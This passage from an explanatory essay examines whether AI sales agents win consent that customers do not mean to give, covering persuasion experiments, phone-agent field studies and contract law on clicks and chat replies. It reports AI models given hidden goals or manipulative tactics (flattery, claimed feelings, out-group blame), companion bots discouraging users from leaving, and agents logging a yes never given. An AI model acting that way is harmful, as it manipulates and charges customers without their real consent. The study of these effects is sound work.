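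Participants could then commit some of their bonus pay. In the policy study, they could donate part of a bonus of about $3 to a campaign group that shared their final view. In the investment study, they could stake an extra dollar on their final mix of funds, and might double it or lose half. In the health study, they could give up part of their bonus for a trial of the supplement they preferred. The campaign groups, funds and supplements were all fictitious, but participants learned this only at the end.

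| Study | Committed money after reading cards | After a chat with a hidden goal | After a chat with manipulative tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 12.1% | 14.6% (odds ratio 1.25) | 14.7% (1.25) |
| Investment | 52.1% | 59.9% (1.38) | 62.3% (1.52) |
| Health | 9.7% | 9.9% (1.02) | 11.0% (1.16) |

An odds ratio compares the odds of something happening in two groups. After a chat that used manipulative tactics, 713 people staked money on their investments and 431 did not, so the odds were 713 ÷ 431, or 1.65. Among people who had read the cards, the odds were 531 ÷ 489, or 1.09. The odds ratio is the first figure divided by the second, or 1.52. A ratio of 1 would mean the chat made no difference.

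The increase in the investment study is statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.28 to 1.81. There was no clear effect in the health study. The policy study's result falls just short of significance, with an interval of 0.99 to 1.58. But in that study, about 40% of people agreed to sign a petition after a chat, compared with 34% after the cards. Signing was free, which may be why people were easier to persuade to sign than to donate.

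We should be careful about calling the investment result manipulation. Before deciding, participants took a quiz on what they could win or lose, so they knew they were staking money and on what terms. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that talking to the model may have helped people engage with the technical details. If so, some invested because they understood the funds better. Others may have become more confident than the facts justified, and we can't tell from the number of people who invested how many did so for each reason.

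Participants in the health study found the model less helpful and more repetitive, perhaps because of its safety training. The health cards, written as reviews from a focus group, were also more persuasive than the cards in the other two studies. A weaker chatbot and stronger cards would produce a small difference even among people who are easy to persuade, so the health result doesn't show that people are more careful with their bodies than with their money.

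Manipulating more did not reliably bring in more money. The researchers checked only the policy conversations for manipulative tactics. When the model was instructed to manipulate, 30.3% of its responses there contained at least one such tactic, more than three times the rate when it had only a hidden goal. Yet almost exactly the same share of people donated in both cases. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in people's views and actions, while blaming an out-group and casting doubt on other sources of information were associated with more. These correlations are exploratory, and the researchers did not correct them for the number of comparisons they made.

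This makes it hard to judge a sale from its transcript. Crude pressure may put customers off, and an agent that uses none of the listed tactics may persuade them just as well as one that does. A regulator who counted manipulative sentences would learn how the agent behaved, but little about how many customers agreed because of that behavior.

Indian participants were more likely than British or American ones to commit money in the policy and health studies. But the totals include people who only read cards, so they do not show that AI was especially persuasive in India.

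### Promises and purchases by phone

In these experiments, participants typed their responses and the researchers provided the money at stake. Field experiments on phone calls are closer to situations where people agree aloud, and they involve real debts and loans.

*How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studies a Chinese online lender that uses both people and AI to call borrowers who have missed a payment. Each month, the lender takes a random tenth of its larger overdue debts. AI handles half of these through the fifth day before people take over, while people handle the other half throughout. By the fifth day, the AI callers had collected less than the human callers, and the difference equaled 12% of the overdue payments. Human callers closed most of this gap once they took over, but about one percentage point remained a year later. Borrowers first called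 by AI were also one to two percentage points more likely to be late with each of their next twelve monthly payments.

This seems to be partly because borrowers made fewer promises to the AI. Human and AI callers both tried to get borrowers to promise to pay. On the first call they answered, borrowers were 21 percentage points less likely to promise to pay if the caller was an AI, and 18 points less likely to pay that day. Those who promised an AI they would pay were also less likely to keep their word. This is surprising, because if only the most willing borrowers make promises to a machine, they should keep them more often. Choi and colleagues suggest that people do not feel they owe a machine anything, or that they mind letting one down less.

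The way the lender recorded promises may also have contributed. Human callers could record a promise only if the borrower clearly said they would pay by the end of the next day, and a false record cost the caller 300 yuan out of a monthly salary of about 5,000. The AI caller sorted each reply into one of seven categories, and if it classified a reply as agreement, it told the borrower that it had recorded a promise. Any vague "yes, yes" misclassified as agreement would later have looked like a broken promise. This is an inference from how the system worked, but in a sale, the same mistake would record consent that the customer never gave.

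A promise that someone doesn't mean has different consequences in debt collection and in sales. A borrower who says "fine, I'll pay" to get rid of a robot can still decide not to send the money. But if a sales agent holds preacquired account information, it can charge the customer's card as soon as the customer says "fine". The finding that people take promises to machines less seriously is therefore not reassuring, because they may also say yes more casually to an agent that can charge them on the strength of that answer.

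The AI callers in this experiment were also primitive by current standards. Most of the evidence comes from calls in 2021 and 2022, when the system followed scripts and spoke in a voice borrowers could easily tell was synthetic. An agent that improvises and sounds human might get more promises, and people might feel more bound by them.

An older experiment suggests that people buy much less when they know they are talking to a machine. Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Machines vs. Humans*, randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive sales calls from a chatbot or a person. The customers came from a financial services company, according to *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times*, a press release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS, and Choi and colleagues describe the offer as an attractive loan renewal. When customers were not told that the caller was a chatbot,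 it sold as well as proficient workers and four times as well as inexperienced ones. When they were told at the start of the call, purchases fell by about 80%.

Most of the people who bought from the undisclosed chatbot would therefore probably not have bought if they had known it was a chatbot. They could still have understood the loan perfectly well and meant to agree to it. Someone who hangs up on a robot has not considered its offer and rejected it. But the result shows that whether customers agree on the phone can depend heavily on who they think is asking, which a record of the loan's terms would not reveal.

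The results of the two phone experiments are compatible. The sales calls offered customers something many of them wanted and could accept within a minute, while the debt calls asked people to pay money they might not have had.

### What people do after the chat

Iannelli and Ai (2026), in *From Prompt to Purchase*, studied everyday chatbot use among people who had agreed to share their web browsing and their conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. When a chatbot recommended a brand to people who had shown no recent interest in it, 7.2% searched for the brand in the following week, compared with 2.9% in similar earlier periods. The share who visited pages selling the brand at online retailers rose from 0.8% to 1.8%. Searches increased far less for rival brands that the chatbot could have named but didn't.

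This was not an experiment, so some of these people might have looked for the brand anyway. Iannelli and Ai could not see purchases, and they work for Scrunch AI, the company that runs the panel. Still, the rise of one percentage point in visits to retail pages is far smaller than the 39-point shift in the book experiment. The chatbots in this study were not necessarily trying to sell anything, which may account for much of the difference. Their users also had to leave the chat, search for the product and open a shop's page before they could spend anything. They could lose interest at any of these steps, which an agent that takes the order itself removes.

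People seem more willing to act on advice they have asked for. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with a representative sample of 2,302 members of the British public. Of those who spent 20 minutes discussing a personal matter such as their health with GPT-4o, 75% later reported following its advice, although this did not improve their well-being. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite what appears to be the same trial, but give 6,474 participants, of whom up to 79% followed the advice, and more than 60% did so even when the stakes were high. The first set of figures comes from the paper's abstract, and the larger ones may come from a later version.

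Both figures are high, but following advice about sleep or a job differs from accepting a charge. The trial is relevant to unintended consent mainly because an agent like Omar's gives advice before it sells.

### How to measure unmeant consent

None of these studies measures how often people agree to something without meaning to. The laboratory experiments involved a free book or a few dollars of bonus pay, and people may guard their own savings more carefully. Participants were also paid, knew they were in a study and had a task to finish. These conditions could make the agents look more persuasive than they are. Other conditions could understate how persuasive agents are. For instance, Salvi and colleagues chose the sponsored books at random, whereas a real seller would match products to customers and might talk to them many times.

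A larger problem is that the experiments mostly measured deliberate choices. Everyone in the book experiment knew they were choosing a book, and everyone in the investment study had taken a quiz on the payouts. Participants in either study could hardly have said yes without noticing, the way Omar did.

People can notice manipulation without resisting it, and resist it without noticing it, so asking them whether they felt manipulated would not fill the gap. In travel and work tasks set by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, participants who received no warning followed 71.7% of the recommendations the AI was steering them towards. Across the whole experiment, people flagged only 4% of the turns that contained flattery and followed the advice 77% of the time. They flagged 14% of the turns in which the AI claimed human feelings or experiences, but still followed the advice 73% of the time. A timely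 warning made people less likely to follow the advice, but no better at spotting the manipulation.

A better experiment would randomly assign real customers who contact a company for help to one of three conditions: an ordinary checkout page, an agent that states the price and asks a separate question about it, or an agent with a sales target and freedom to choose its words. All three would offer the same add-on at the same price. Soon afterwards, before any receipt arrived, the researchers would ask each customer what they had agreed to, what it would cost and for how long. They would offer to pay for correct answers, to discourage customers from guessing or saving face, and check the answers against the company's log.

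| Kind of unmeant consent | What the researchers would look for |
|---|---|
| Unnoticed | The customer said yes, but reports having agreed to nothing |
| Misunderstood | The customer knows about the purchase but gets the price, the length or the product wrong |
| Pressured | The customer states the terms correctly but wanted to refuse, and cancels when they can do so in private |
| Never given | The log records a yes, but independent readers find none in the full transcript |

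Afterwards, every buyer would be able to cancel with one click. To avoid the ambiguity in the book experiment, the researchers would vary what buyers read before deciding whether to cancel. Half would see only the terms, such as "$12 a month for at least a year". The other half would also learn whether the seller had told the agent to promote the product. Cancellations in the first group would come from people who had not understood the terms or had changed their minds, and any extra cancellations in the second would be a reaction to the steering. Cancellations by people who bought through the checkout page would show how many buyers change their minds about this product however they buy it.

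The researchers would need to report the results per buyer and per customer. Suppose 1,000 customers see a checkout page, 50 buy, and one of those buyers is mistaken about the terms. Another 1,000 talk to the sales agent, 150 buy, and 15 are mistaken. The error rate among buyers rises fivefold, from 2% to 10%, but the number of mistaken customers rises fifteenfold because the agent also sells to three times as many people.

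Such an experiment would have to be large. If 1% of buyers misunderstood the purchase on the checkout page and 3% did so with the agent, the number of buyers needed in each group, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, would be about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.03 × 0.97) ÷ (0.03 − 0.01)² ≈ 760.

If one customer in ten buys, the experiment would need about 7,600 customers per group. Salvi and colleagues had about 400, which was enough to detect the ten-point differences in book choices they were looking for. A support line that handles thousands of chats a day could reach 7,600 quickly, so the company that deploys the agent could run this experiment much more easily than a university.

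The experiment is ethically difficult because the purchase has to feel real and some people will make it by mistake. The researchers could address this by holding every charge until the customer had answered the questions and had a chance to cancel. A deployer that did not want to run an experiment could still compare customers who bought through the agent with those who bought through the checkout page, counting how many in each group cancel or complain within a few days of their first charge. The two groups might differ in other ways. Some people also never look at their statements, so a low number of complaints would not prove that everyone had meant to buy.

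## When does a click or a spoken yes make a contract?

A judge deciding whether a contract exists asks what a reasonable person on the other side would have taken the customer's words and actions to mean. This test, called the objective theory of contract, holds some people to agreements they did not mean to make. An experimenter can instead ask customers what they thought they had agreed to.

### A farm sold on a restaurant bill

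The standard American example is *Lucy v. Zehmer*, which Virginia's highest court decided in 1954. W. O. Lucy had wanted A. H. Zehmer's farm for years. In December 1952 he took a bottle of whiskey to Zehmer's restaurant and offered him $50,000 for the farm. After some drinking and a long discussion, Zehmer wrote on the back of a restaurant bill that he and his wife agreed to sell. She signed after he whispered to her that it was a joke. Lucy, who did not hear the whisper, pocketed the paper, arranged for his brother to put up half the money and hired a lawyer to check the title.

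Zehmer refused to hand over the farm, saying he had been drunk and that both men had been bluffing. The court ordered the sale because Lucy had good reason to take Zehmer seriously. The men had discussed the terms, Zehmer had rewritten the paper so that his wife could sign it too, and the price was fair. Zehmer's real state of mind did not matter as long as he kept it from Lucy.

If private intentions decided such cases, anyone who regretted a bargain could claim to have been joking, and the other side could rarely disprove it. People like Lucy also spend money relying on what others tell them. And the speaker can usually prevent a misunderstanding most easily, because he chooses the words. This last reason is weaker when the deployer's agent has worded the question and the customer types only "ok".

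The rule protects only a listener who was honestly and reasonably mistaken. Under the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, if one party knows or has reason to know that the other means something different, and the other has no reason to know of the difference, the innocent party's meaning prevails. If Lucy had overheard the whisper, there would have been no contract. The Australian judge in the Select insurance case reasoned similarly about some of the recorded calls.

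This limit also helps the woman whose phone had stopped backing up her photos. The chatbot had not mentioned a plan or a price, so nobody who read the exchange could reasonably take her "ok" as a promise to pay a monthly charge, no matter how the company logged it.

It is less clear whose knowledge counts when the listener is a machine. Singapore's Court of Appeal dealt with a simpler version of this problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), where trading software had exchanged cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate. The majority looked at the programmer's knowledge and let the trades stand because he had not known of the other side's mistake. That software was deterministic, so the same input always gave the same output. Nobody who sets up a language model can foresee its questions so exactly. A court could instead ask what the deployer had reason to know, for instance from many complaints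 by customers who denied buying anything.

Lies told by a third person generally do not prevent a contract from forming. In *Beckett v. Bitcoin Depot* (February 2026), which the law firm Proskauer describes, the victim of a cryptocurrency scam had accepted the terms of a Bitcoin machine's operator before completing the transactions. A federal court in Indiana held the victim to those terms and sent the dispute with the operator to arbitration.

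### Agreeing to terms that nobody reads

Most American disputes about clicks are over whether the customer agreed to the seller's terms, rather than whether the customer bought anything. Katherine Chabolla knew she had bought a discounted month of gym classes from ClassPass in January 2020. ClassPass paused her charges during the pandemic, and she sued after it resumed them. The company replied that its terms of use required private arbitration instead of a lawsuit. She could buy the classes without opening those terms, and in *Chabolla v. ClassPass* (2025) the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, had to decide whether she had agreed to them.

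Under the doctrine of inquiry notice, American courts can hold people to terms they have not read if a reasonable user would have noticed that the terms existed. The website must give reasonably conspicuous notice of the terms, and the user must then do something that unambiguously shows assent. The National Law Review's *From Click to Contract* (2026) finds the same two-part rule in recent decisions from four federal appeals courts.

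Courts routinely enforce a "clickwrap", where the user ticks a box or presses "I agree". They consistently refuse to enforce a "browsewrap", where the site treats browsing as acceptance. Most litigation is about the "sign-in wrap" in between, where a line of text says that some other act, such as pressing "Continue", also counts as acceptance. Chabolla went through three such screens.

| What the screen asked for | Notice | Button | Why it did not bind her |
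|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | "By clicking 'Sign up with Facebook' or 'Continue,' I agree…" | Continue | The notice was in small gray type, below a Facebook button that she had no reason to look at |
| Name | "By signing up you agree…" | Continue | No button said "sign up", so a user could not tell which act counted |
| Payment details | "I agree to the Terms of Use…" | Redeem now | Nothing explained that pressing the button meant agreeing, and nearby text about gift cards added to the confusion |

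ClassPass explained what the click meant only on the first screen, where the explanation was hard to notice. The notice was more prominent on the other two screens. ClassPass argued that the three screens together made it obvious that clicking meant agreeing. The majority answered that "three faulty notices do not equal a proper one", and that nobody could infer from a click on one screen that the user agreed to a notice shown only on the next. ClassPass had the burden of proof, and it had promised "no commitments" on its website.

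Judge Bybee dissented. Chabolla had passed three notices, pressed three buttons and typed in her card number, and she knew the plan would renew at $79 a month. He thought a reasonable person would call that agreement, and he warned that tiny differences between websites would now produce opposite results.

Two months later, in *Godun v. JustAnswer LLC* (2025), the Ninth Circuit applied the test to a chat service that connects people with experts. The plaintiffs had paid between $1 and $5 to ask a question. Under the company's terms, that payment also enrolled them in a subscription costing $46 to $60 a month. The Federal Trade Commission has also sued JustAnswer.

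The notice on the payment page Tasha Davis saw was inadequate because it was small, gray on gray and away from the "Start my trial" button. Kristie Nelson saw a later version in a more readable color, but it was still small and in the wrong place. The type of purchase also mattered, because people making a small one-off payment have little reason to look for a continuing commitment.

Kseniya Godun and two other plaintiffs saw a JustAnswer page with a pre-ticked box, the words "I agree" and a button that read "Connect now". The judges found no assent, because nothing told users that pressing the button would accept the terms. The notice needed a phrase such as "By clicking connect now" or "By chatting". The judges did not decide whether the notice was conspicuous. JustAnswer argued that the whole context made the meaning clear, but the court held that context bears only on whether a user should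 have noticed the terms. It added that the result might have been different if the users had ticked the box themselves.

### Must a business spell out what a click means?

Judge Nelson wrote the *Godun* opinion and a separate concurrence criticising the precedent it applied. He argued that under traditional contract law, people show agreement if they act voluntarily and ought to know that the other side may infer agreement, even if nobody tells them what their act means. In his view, his court had come close to demanding "magic words" by insisting on an explanation. He urged it to follow the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York.

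The Second Circuit had taken the looser approach in *Najah Edmundson v. Klarna Inc* (2023). Edmundson had paid for a GameStop purchase in four installments through Klarna, a buy-now-pay-later company. Klarna's screen included the words "I agree to the payment terms" and a button reading "Confirm and continue", but it did not say that pressing the button meant agreeing. The judges held that a reasonable user would understand that it did, because she was getting credit and starting a continuing relationship with the lender. Covington's *Second Circuit Steps In to Reverse Decision Refusing to Enforce Click Wrap* (2023) notes that the screen had only one link and one button, both visible without scrolling. Zaslowsky's *Second Circuit Decides That Provider of Buy Now Pay Later Service Afforded* (2024) reports that the court accepted that Klarna could have given more detailed instructions, but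 this did not change the result.

Judge Nelson's history may be right, but the stricter rule suits conversations better than checkout pages. A button marked "Place order" does one thing, and most people know roughly what that is, whereas "yes please" can answer any question. Without an explanation, a customer may have no reason to think that this particular yes will cost money.

Even when courts apply the same test, results are hard to predict. Proskauer's *Online Contract Formation Turns on Design and Context* (2026) compares two appeals from that year. In *Tejon v. Zeus Networks*, a video subscriber was not bound by terms linked in small gray text beneath two large red buttons. In *Dahdah v. Rocket Mortgage*, a man who pressed "Calculate your FREE results" on a mortgage website was bound to arbitrate, because the notice directly below the button said that clicking it meant consent.

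ClassPass won a similar case in April 2026. A federal judge in California held another customer to its terms after she went through comparable screens, one headed "Sign up". Goldman (2026), in *Remember When the Ninth Circuit Rejected Classpass' TOS Formation?*, objects that the judge relied on what consumers expect without citing evidence of what they think. This is a serious weakness in a test based on a reasonable user. Most people in the book experiment did not notice the steering despite a warning and labels, so even conspicuous text does not guarantee that people understand why it matters.

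### Does a typed or spoken yes count?

A spoken agreement can be a valid contract. Open Legal Blog Archive's *Contract Need Not Be in Writing* (2026) reports a March 2026 decision in which a New York judge repeated that a contract need not be in writing. The parties must still agree on the essential terms, which is another difficulty for a company whose agent never mentioned the price.

In most states, the contracts that need a signed record include sales of land, sales of goods for $500 or more, and agreements that nobody could complete within a year. Omar's Mobile Backup deal might be in the last group. If its minimum year starts after the free month, the deal runs for thirteen months, and the company would need a record signed by Omar.

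The American rules on electronic signatures come from the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 and the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law that every state except New York has adopted. Both define an electronic signature as an "electronic sound, symbol, or process" that is connected with a record and that a person makes or adopts with the intent to sign it. A recorded "yes" can therefore be a signature, but the speaker must intend to sign, and Omar's "perfect" only confirmed a time.

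When another law requires a business to give a consumer information in writing, E-SIGN often lets the business send it electronically if the consumer has agreed to this. But a phone conversation, or a recording of one, generally does not count as an electronic record for that purpose, so a voice agent cannot satisfy such a law by reading the information aloud.

Under UETA, a program can also make a contract for a business even if no employee takes part or knows about the individual deal. The rule is stricter for the customer, who can form a contract with an automated agent by doing something that she is free to refuse and that she knows or has reason to know will cause the agent to complete the transaction. The woman with the photos had no reason to know that "ok" would start a subscription, so her reply does not meet this description.

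The same rules can bind a deployer to an offer it does not want to honor. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Agentic Commerce Is Coming* (2026) raises the possibility that ordinary agency law will bind companies to contracts that their AI agents negotiate. This could happen through ratification, where a business adopts a deal after the fact, for example by knowingly keeping the customer's money. A company that relies on its agent's record that a customer said yes would struggle to argue that the agent had no authority to quote the price.

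Patel (2026) points out in *Contracting By Agent* that courts can settle such cases without deciding whether a machine has intentions. It is harder to identify which act counts as acceptance. It might be a confirmation typed in the chat, a setting chosen weeks earlier or the payment itself, and none of these proves on its own that the customer accepted every term of the deal.

### Terms inside a chat window

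The clearest recent ruling on terms in a chat window, *Skaggs v. X.AI* (August 2026), concerns the terms for using a chatbot, not a purchase made through one. Austin Skaggs, a Californian, accused xAI of passing on private information he had typed into its chatbot, Grok. xAI wanted to move the case to Texas, as its terms provided. PPC Land's *xAI loses Texas venue bid as court finds Grok terms too faint* describes the order in detail.

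The chat screen had a notice that read "By messaging Grok, you agree to our Terms and Privacy Policy". Skaggs called this a browsewrap. The judge disagreed, because a visitor who sent no message would have agreed to nothing. She also thought that someone who opens an optional account and keeps using it for sensitive questions should expect some terms to apply. But the text box was in the top third of the screen and the notice was at the very bottom, with empty space between them. The links were not underlined, and only a change from light gray to white set them apart. Skaggs had not received adequate notice, so he had not accepted the terms.

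Better placement might have changed the result. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Are Your Terms of Use Enforceable?* describes a similar notice at the bottom of ChatGPT's homepage, under which messaging the chatbot counts as agreement to OpenAI's terms. If such a notice is conspicuous, a user could accept an arbitration clause just by sending a first question about dinner. Accepting the terms of use this way would not show that the user later agreed to buy anything.

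There appears to be no reported American ruling from 2025 or 2026 on whether a customer bought something, or accepted terms, by saying yes to an AI voice agent or informally typing yes to an AI sales agent. The likely answers have to come from website cases and ordinary contract law.

Suppose that a shop's chat opens with a greeting that links to its terms, and the customer orders a coat forty messages later, when the link is far out of view. In *Godun*, the court disregarded notices shown to users after they had signed up, partly because the notices were separate in time from the transaction. A notice long before the transaction has a similar problem. The order also fails the second half of the test if the greeting never said that ordering would accept the terms. The customer has probably bought the coat, because she asked for it at a stated price, but the linked terms probably do not bind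 her. The shop would have a much better case if the agent repeated the link next to the final question and explained what she would be agreeing to by saying yes.

A customer's yes is more likely to make a contract when the terms appear in the same message as the question she is answering. If an agent writes "Mobile Backup is free for a month, then $12 a month for at least a year. Shall I add it to your account?" and the customer types "sounds good", most courts would probably find a contract. She could see the price and the length of the commitment just before she replied, and she could tell from the question that a yes would add the service to her account.

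In *South West Terminal v. Achter Land & Cattle* (2023), a Canadian court held that a farmer had accepted a contract by replying with a thumbs-up emoji. A grain buyer had texted him a photograph of a contract for flax and asked him to confirm it. The farmer said he had only meant to acknowledge receipt, but the court ordered him to pay about C$82,000 for failing to deliver. He had confirmed earlier contracts with texts such as "ok" and "looks good", and had then delivered the grain. A consumer dealing with a sales agent for the first time has no such history, so the wording of the question matters more.

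If the agent had written only "We have a backup plan that might suit you, from $12 a month", "sounds good" would more naturally express interest. In Omar's chat, both halves of the test fail, because the price was deep in a checklist and his reply answered a different question. Goldman, in *Grok's TOS Formation Failed*, reads the *Skaggs* ruling as accepting that people stop reading once they reach text that does not apply to them. Many people would stop before the ninth point of a list about moving house.

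A voice agent's terms have no type size or color to examine, so a court would have to ask whether a reasonable caller would have heard and understood them, and whether the agent asked a clear question immediately afterwards. If the agent states the price and the minimum term at a normal speed, asks "Do you want to buy this?" and hears "yes", the caller has probably made an oral contract on those terms. She has probably not accepted twenty pages of further terms just because the agent mentioned that they were on the website. She had no link to click during the call, as she would have had on a website. *The Ninth Circuit's Flood of TOS Formation Cases* (Goldman, 2025) describes a Lands' End case from August 2025 in which the link was broken and the Ninth Circuit held that no contract had formed.

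A company might try to fill the gap by sending the terms after the call. Ballard Spahr (2026), a law firm, describes a Ninth Circuit ruling against Thermo Fisher, which had emailed an arbitration agreement to its staff and treated a failure to opt out as acceptance. The company could prove it had sent the emails, but not that the employee had opened them, and the court held that silence alone was not assent. The Israeli firm Afik & Co. (2026) reports a case in which a customer agreed on a price by text message with a telephone company's sales representative. The company then emailed him a summary with extra charges, and he did not reply. The court held the company to the text messages and awarded him compensation.

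In *Thompson v. Brew Culture* (August 2025), however, a federal court in Mississippi enforced an arbitration clause against a woman who had joined a coffee shop's text-message rewards program. According to the National Law Review's *Signed by Silence?* (2025), her only possible act of agreement was failing to answer a text. The ruling is a poor basis for a sales system, because silence is usually not acceptance, and a customer who has just hung up has even less reason to expect that ignoring a message will commit her to something.

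### English and European differences

English courts have also judged agreement objectively since *Smith v Hughes* (1871). But legislation sets a different rule for consumer purchases online. Under the EU's Consumer Rights Directive of 2011, a trader must make sure that a consumer who places an order electronically explicitly acknowledges that she will have to pay. Any button used to place the order must carry words such as "order with obligation to pay". If the trader breaks this rule, the order does not bind the consumer. Britain kept this rule after leaving the EU.

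The EU's Court of Justice applied the rule strictly in 2022, in a case about a hotel booking made with a button marked "complete booking". The court held that only the words on the button counted, not the information around it. Relying on a typed "sounds good" would therefore be much riskier for a seller in Europe than in the United States, even if the previous message gave the price. For phone sales, the directive lets each country require consumers to sign the offer or send written consent before they are bound.

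German law has long dealt with people who appear to agree without meaning to. In a textbook example, a visitor to a wine auction in Trier waves to a friend, and the auctioneer takes the wave as a bid. Germany's Federal Court of Justice held in 1984, in a case about a bank guarantee, that such an act can count as a declaration if the person could have realised with due care how others would take it. The person can cancel for mistake if they act promptly, but must then compensate the other side for what it lost by relying on the declaration, unless it knew or should have known about the mistake. Because of that exception, a deployer whose agent had asked a vague question might struggle to get compensation.

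## When can a person get out of an agreement won by manipulation?

A customer can sometimes cancel a contract because of how the other side won her agreement. Lawyers call such a contract voidable. It binds both sides unless the wronged party cancels it, and each side then generally returns what it received. Omar, who was moving flat, probably has nothing to cancel, because he and his broadband company never made a contract for Mobile Backup. If the agent had stated the price and the minimum term just before he typed "sounds good", he would probably be bound, and whether he could cancel would depend on how the agent had persuaded him.

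### False statements and slanted ones

His best argument would be misrepresentation. Under American law, he would have to show that the company made a false statement of fact, that the statement was either fraudulent or important enough to sway a reasonable buyer, that it led him to agree, and that he was justified in relying on it. If the statement was important enough, he would not have to prove that anyone meant to deceive him, which helps when an agent invents a claim that nobody at the company told it to make.

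Omar would have a good claim if the agent had falsely told him that the network in his new street would be down all weekend. *A Contract Law Perspective on Manipulative Persuasive Technology* (Faraoni, 2024), a doctoral thesis on English and Italian law, describes a shop's chatbot that falsely tells a customer that his friends have just bought a product and that only one is left. English law already covers this, because the lie affects the customer just as it would if a human had told it.

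True but slanted statements are harder to challenge. The agent might tell Omar that some customers wait two weeks for a connection after moving, but leave out that almost all customers are connected the same day. Courts can treat a half-truth as a misrepresentation if the missing facts make it misleading. In an English case that Faraoni describes, a seller's solicitor said he knew of no restrictions on the land, which was true only because he had not checked. However, sellers generally have no duty to volunteer facts, and vague praise does not count as a statement of fact. So an agent that praises its own plan and never mentions a cheaper one is usually safe from challenge. The agents in the book experiment also rarely told plain lies.

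Sellers can also use a disclaimer to weaken a customer's claim that it was reasonable to rely on the seller's statements. Wilkinson-Ryan (2025), in *The Psychology of Misleadingness*, notes that every Amazon buyer agrees to a clause saying that Amazon makes no representations of any kind. She argues that the doctrines of misrepresentation, duress and unconscionability are so restrictive that they seem to cover only "textbook villains taking advantage of perfect innocents".

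### Mistakes that the seller should have noticed

A customer who misunderstood a deal can sometimes cancel it on the ground of mistake, even if no one lied to her. Under the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, she can do so if she was wrong about a basic assumption, the error made the deal materially worse for her, and she had not taken the risk of being wrong. She must also show that the seller caused the mistake, that the seller had reason to know of it, or that enforcing the contract would be unconscionable.

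If Omar had typed "sounds good, I'm only here for six months anyway", the agent would have had reason to know that he had missed the one-year minimum. A careful salesperson would have corrected him. If he had typed only "sounds good", his misunderstanding would probably not help him get out of the agreement.

English law also distinguishes a mistake about the terms from a mistake about the reasons for buying. In *Smith v Hughes*, the buyer wanted old oats and received new ones. He was bound if he had merely believed that the oats were old, but not if he had believed that the seller was *promising* old oats and the seller knew he believed this. By the same reasoning, Omar's mistaken belief that his broadband was unreliable does not let him cancel, unless the company gave him that idea with a false statement.

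### A special rule for errors made with machines

UETA, the American model law on electronic transactions, goes further than the ordinary law of mistake. Under section 10, an individual who makes an error in dealing with another party's electronic agent can avoid the effect of the resulting electronic record if the agent gave her no opportunity to prevent or correct the error. To do so, she must promptly notify the other party once she learns of the error, say that she did not intend to be bound, and take reasonable steps to return what she received, or to destroy it if the other party tells her to. She must also not have used what she received or gained any benefit or value from it.

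California's version, which FindLaw reproduces, expressly requires her to meet all of these conditions. A business cannot remove the right through its terms of use (Massachusetts General Court, *Section 10*).

The drafters' official comment gives the example of a buyer who types 1,000 when she means 100. A human seller might hear from her before shipping anything, but a machine may act immediately. The comment suggests showing her a confirmation screen with everything she entered, or sending back a confirmation that she must accept before the order goes through. If the business does either, it has given her a chance to correct the error, and she can no longer use this part of section 10.

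The woman whose phone had stopped backing up her photos meets several of the requirements. The chatbot charged her card as soon as she typed "ok", without asking her to confirm anything. She didn't find the charge until three weeks later, but the duty to notify the company promptly starts only when she learns of the error. She is in time if she complains the day she finds the charge.

It is less clear that she made the kind of error section 10 covers. She typed the word she meant to type but misunderstood the question. The company could point to the official comment, which limits the section to errors in transmission and leaves other errors to the law of mistake. She could reply that the section covers an error made "in dealing with the electronic agent", and that this phrase is broad enough to include accepting an offer she did not know about. Her reading fits the phrase better, but the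 drafters' example of a typing slip favours the company.

Her larger problem is that her phone has been saving photos to the paid space for three weeks. The official comment counts even access to information as a benefit, because nobody can give it back. A strict court could therefore refuse to let her avoid the charge, although she never wanted the plan. Section 10 works best for an unwanted parcel that the buyer leaves sealed, and badly for a subscription that starts at once and runs in the background. Omar might do slightly better if his broadband never failed, because he could say he had received nothing. The company would answer that cover, like insurance, has value even if nobody uses it.

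Deployers could try to escape section 10 by adding a second question. If the storage chatbot had asked "All good?" before charging the card, the woman would probably have said yes again. Such a question should not count as an opportunity to correct a mistake, because it doesn't show her what she is about to buy. The confirmation screen in the official comment works because it shows the buyer the details she has entered.

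### Pressure without a threat

LibreTexts' *Duress and Undue Influence* divides duress into physical force and improper threats. A customer who says she was threatened must usually show that the threat left her no reasonable alternative. Some courts are stricter, and ICLE, which publishes guidance for Michigan lawyers, notes that recent cases there suggest only illegal conduct counts as duress. English judges ask whether the pressure was illegitimate, and they may also consider whether the victim had a practical alternative and protested at the time.

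Suppose the storage chatbot had threatened to erase the woman's photos unless she upgraded. If the company had promised to keep the photos and she had no time to copy them, she might have a claim. If its terms allowed it to delete them after a month's notice, she probably would not, because the company would only be threatening to do something it was entitled to do.

Most persuasive agents do not need threats. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) found that when companion chatbots try to stop users from leaving, intense or openly controlling messages are more likely to produce a backlash, while subtler appeals to the fear of missing out can keep people chatting without their noticing. Businesses may therefore find the tactics closest to duress the least attractive.

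Undue influence requires no threat. The Restatement defines it as unfair persuasion of someone who is under the persuader's domination, or who is justified by their relationship in assuming that the persuader will not act against her welfare. English courts presume that one person has influence over the other in some relationships, such as solicitor and client or doctor and patient. To presume that the influence was *undue*, they also look for a transaction that calls for an explanation, such as a gift too large to be put down to ordinary friendship.

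Omar would fail on both points. He has no special relationship with his broadband company, and people routinely buy backup connections. Someone who has confided in a companion chatbot for a year has a better argument, especially if the chatbot has often told her it cares about her. Courts can recognise relationships of trust outside the usual list. But she would have to persuade a judge that her trust was reasonable, and the deployer would point to every notice reminding her that she was talking to software. If she had agreed only to a small monthly upgrade, that would not call for much explanation.

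Lambert and Sharpe are more hopeful in *Neurotechnology & the law*, arguing that existing law on undue influence and unconscionable conduct can cover exploitation through devices that read brain signals. If courts accept that, they could apply similar reasoning to an agent that exploits what users tell it.

### Unwanted things at a fair price

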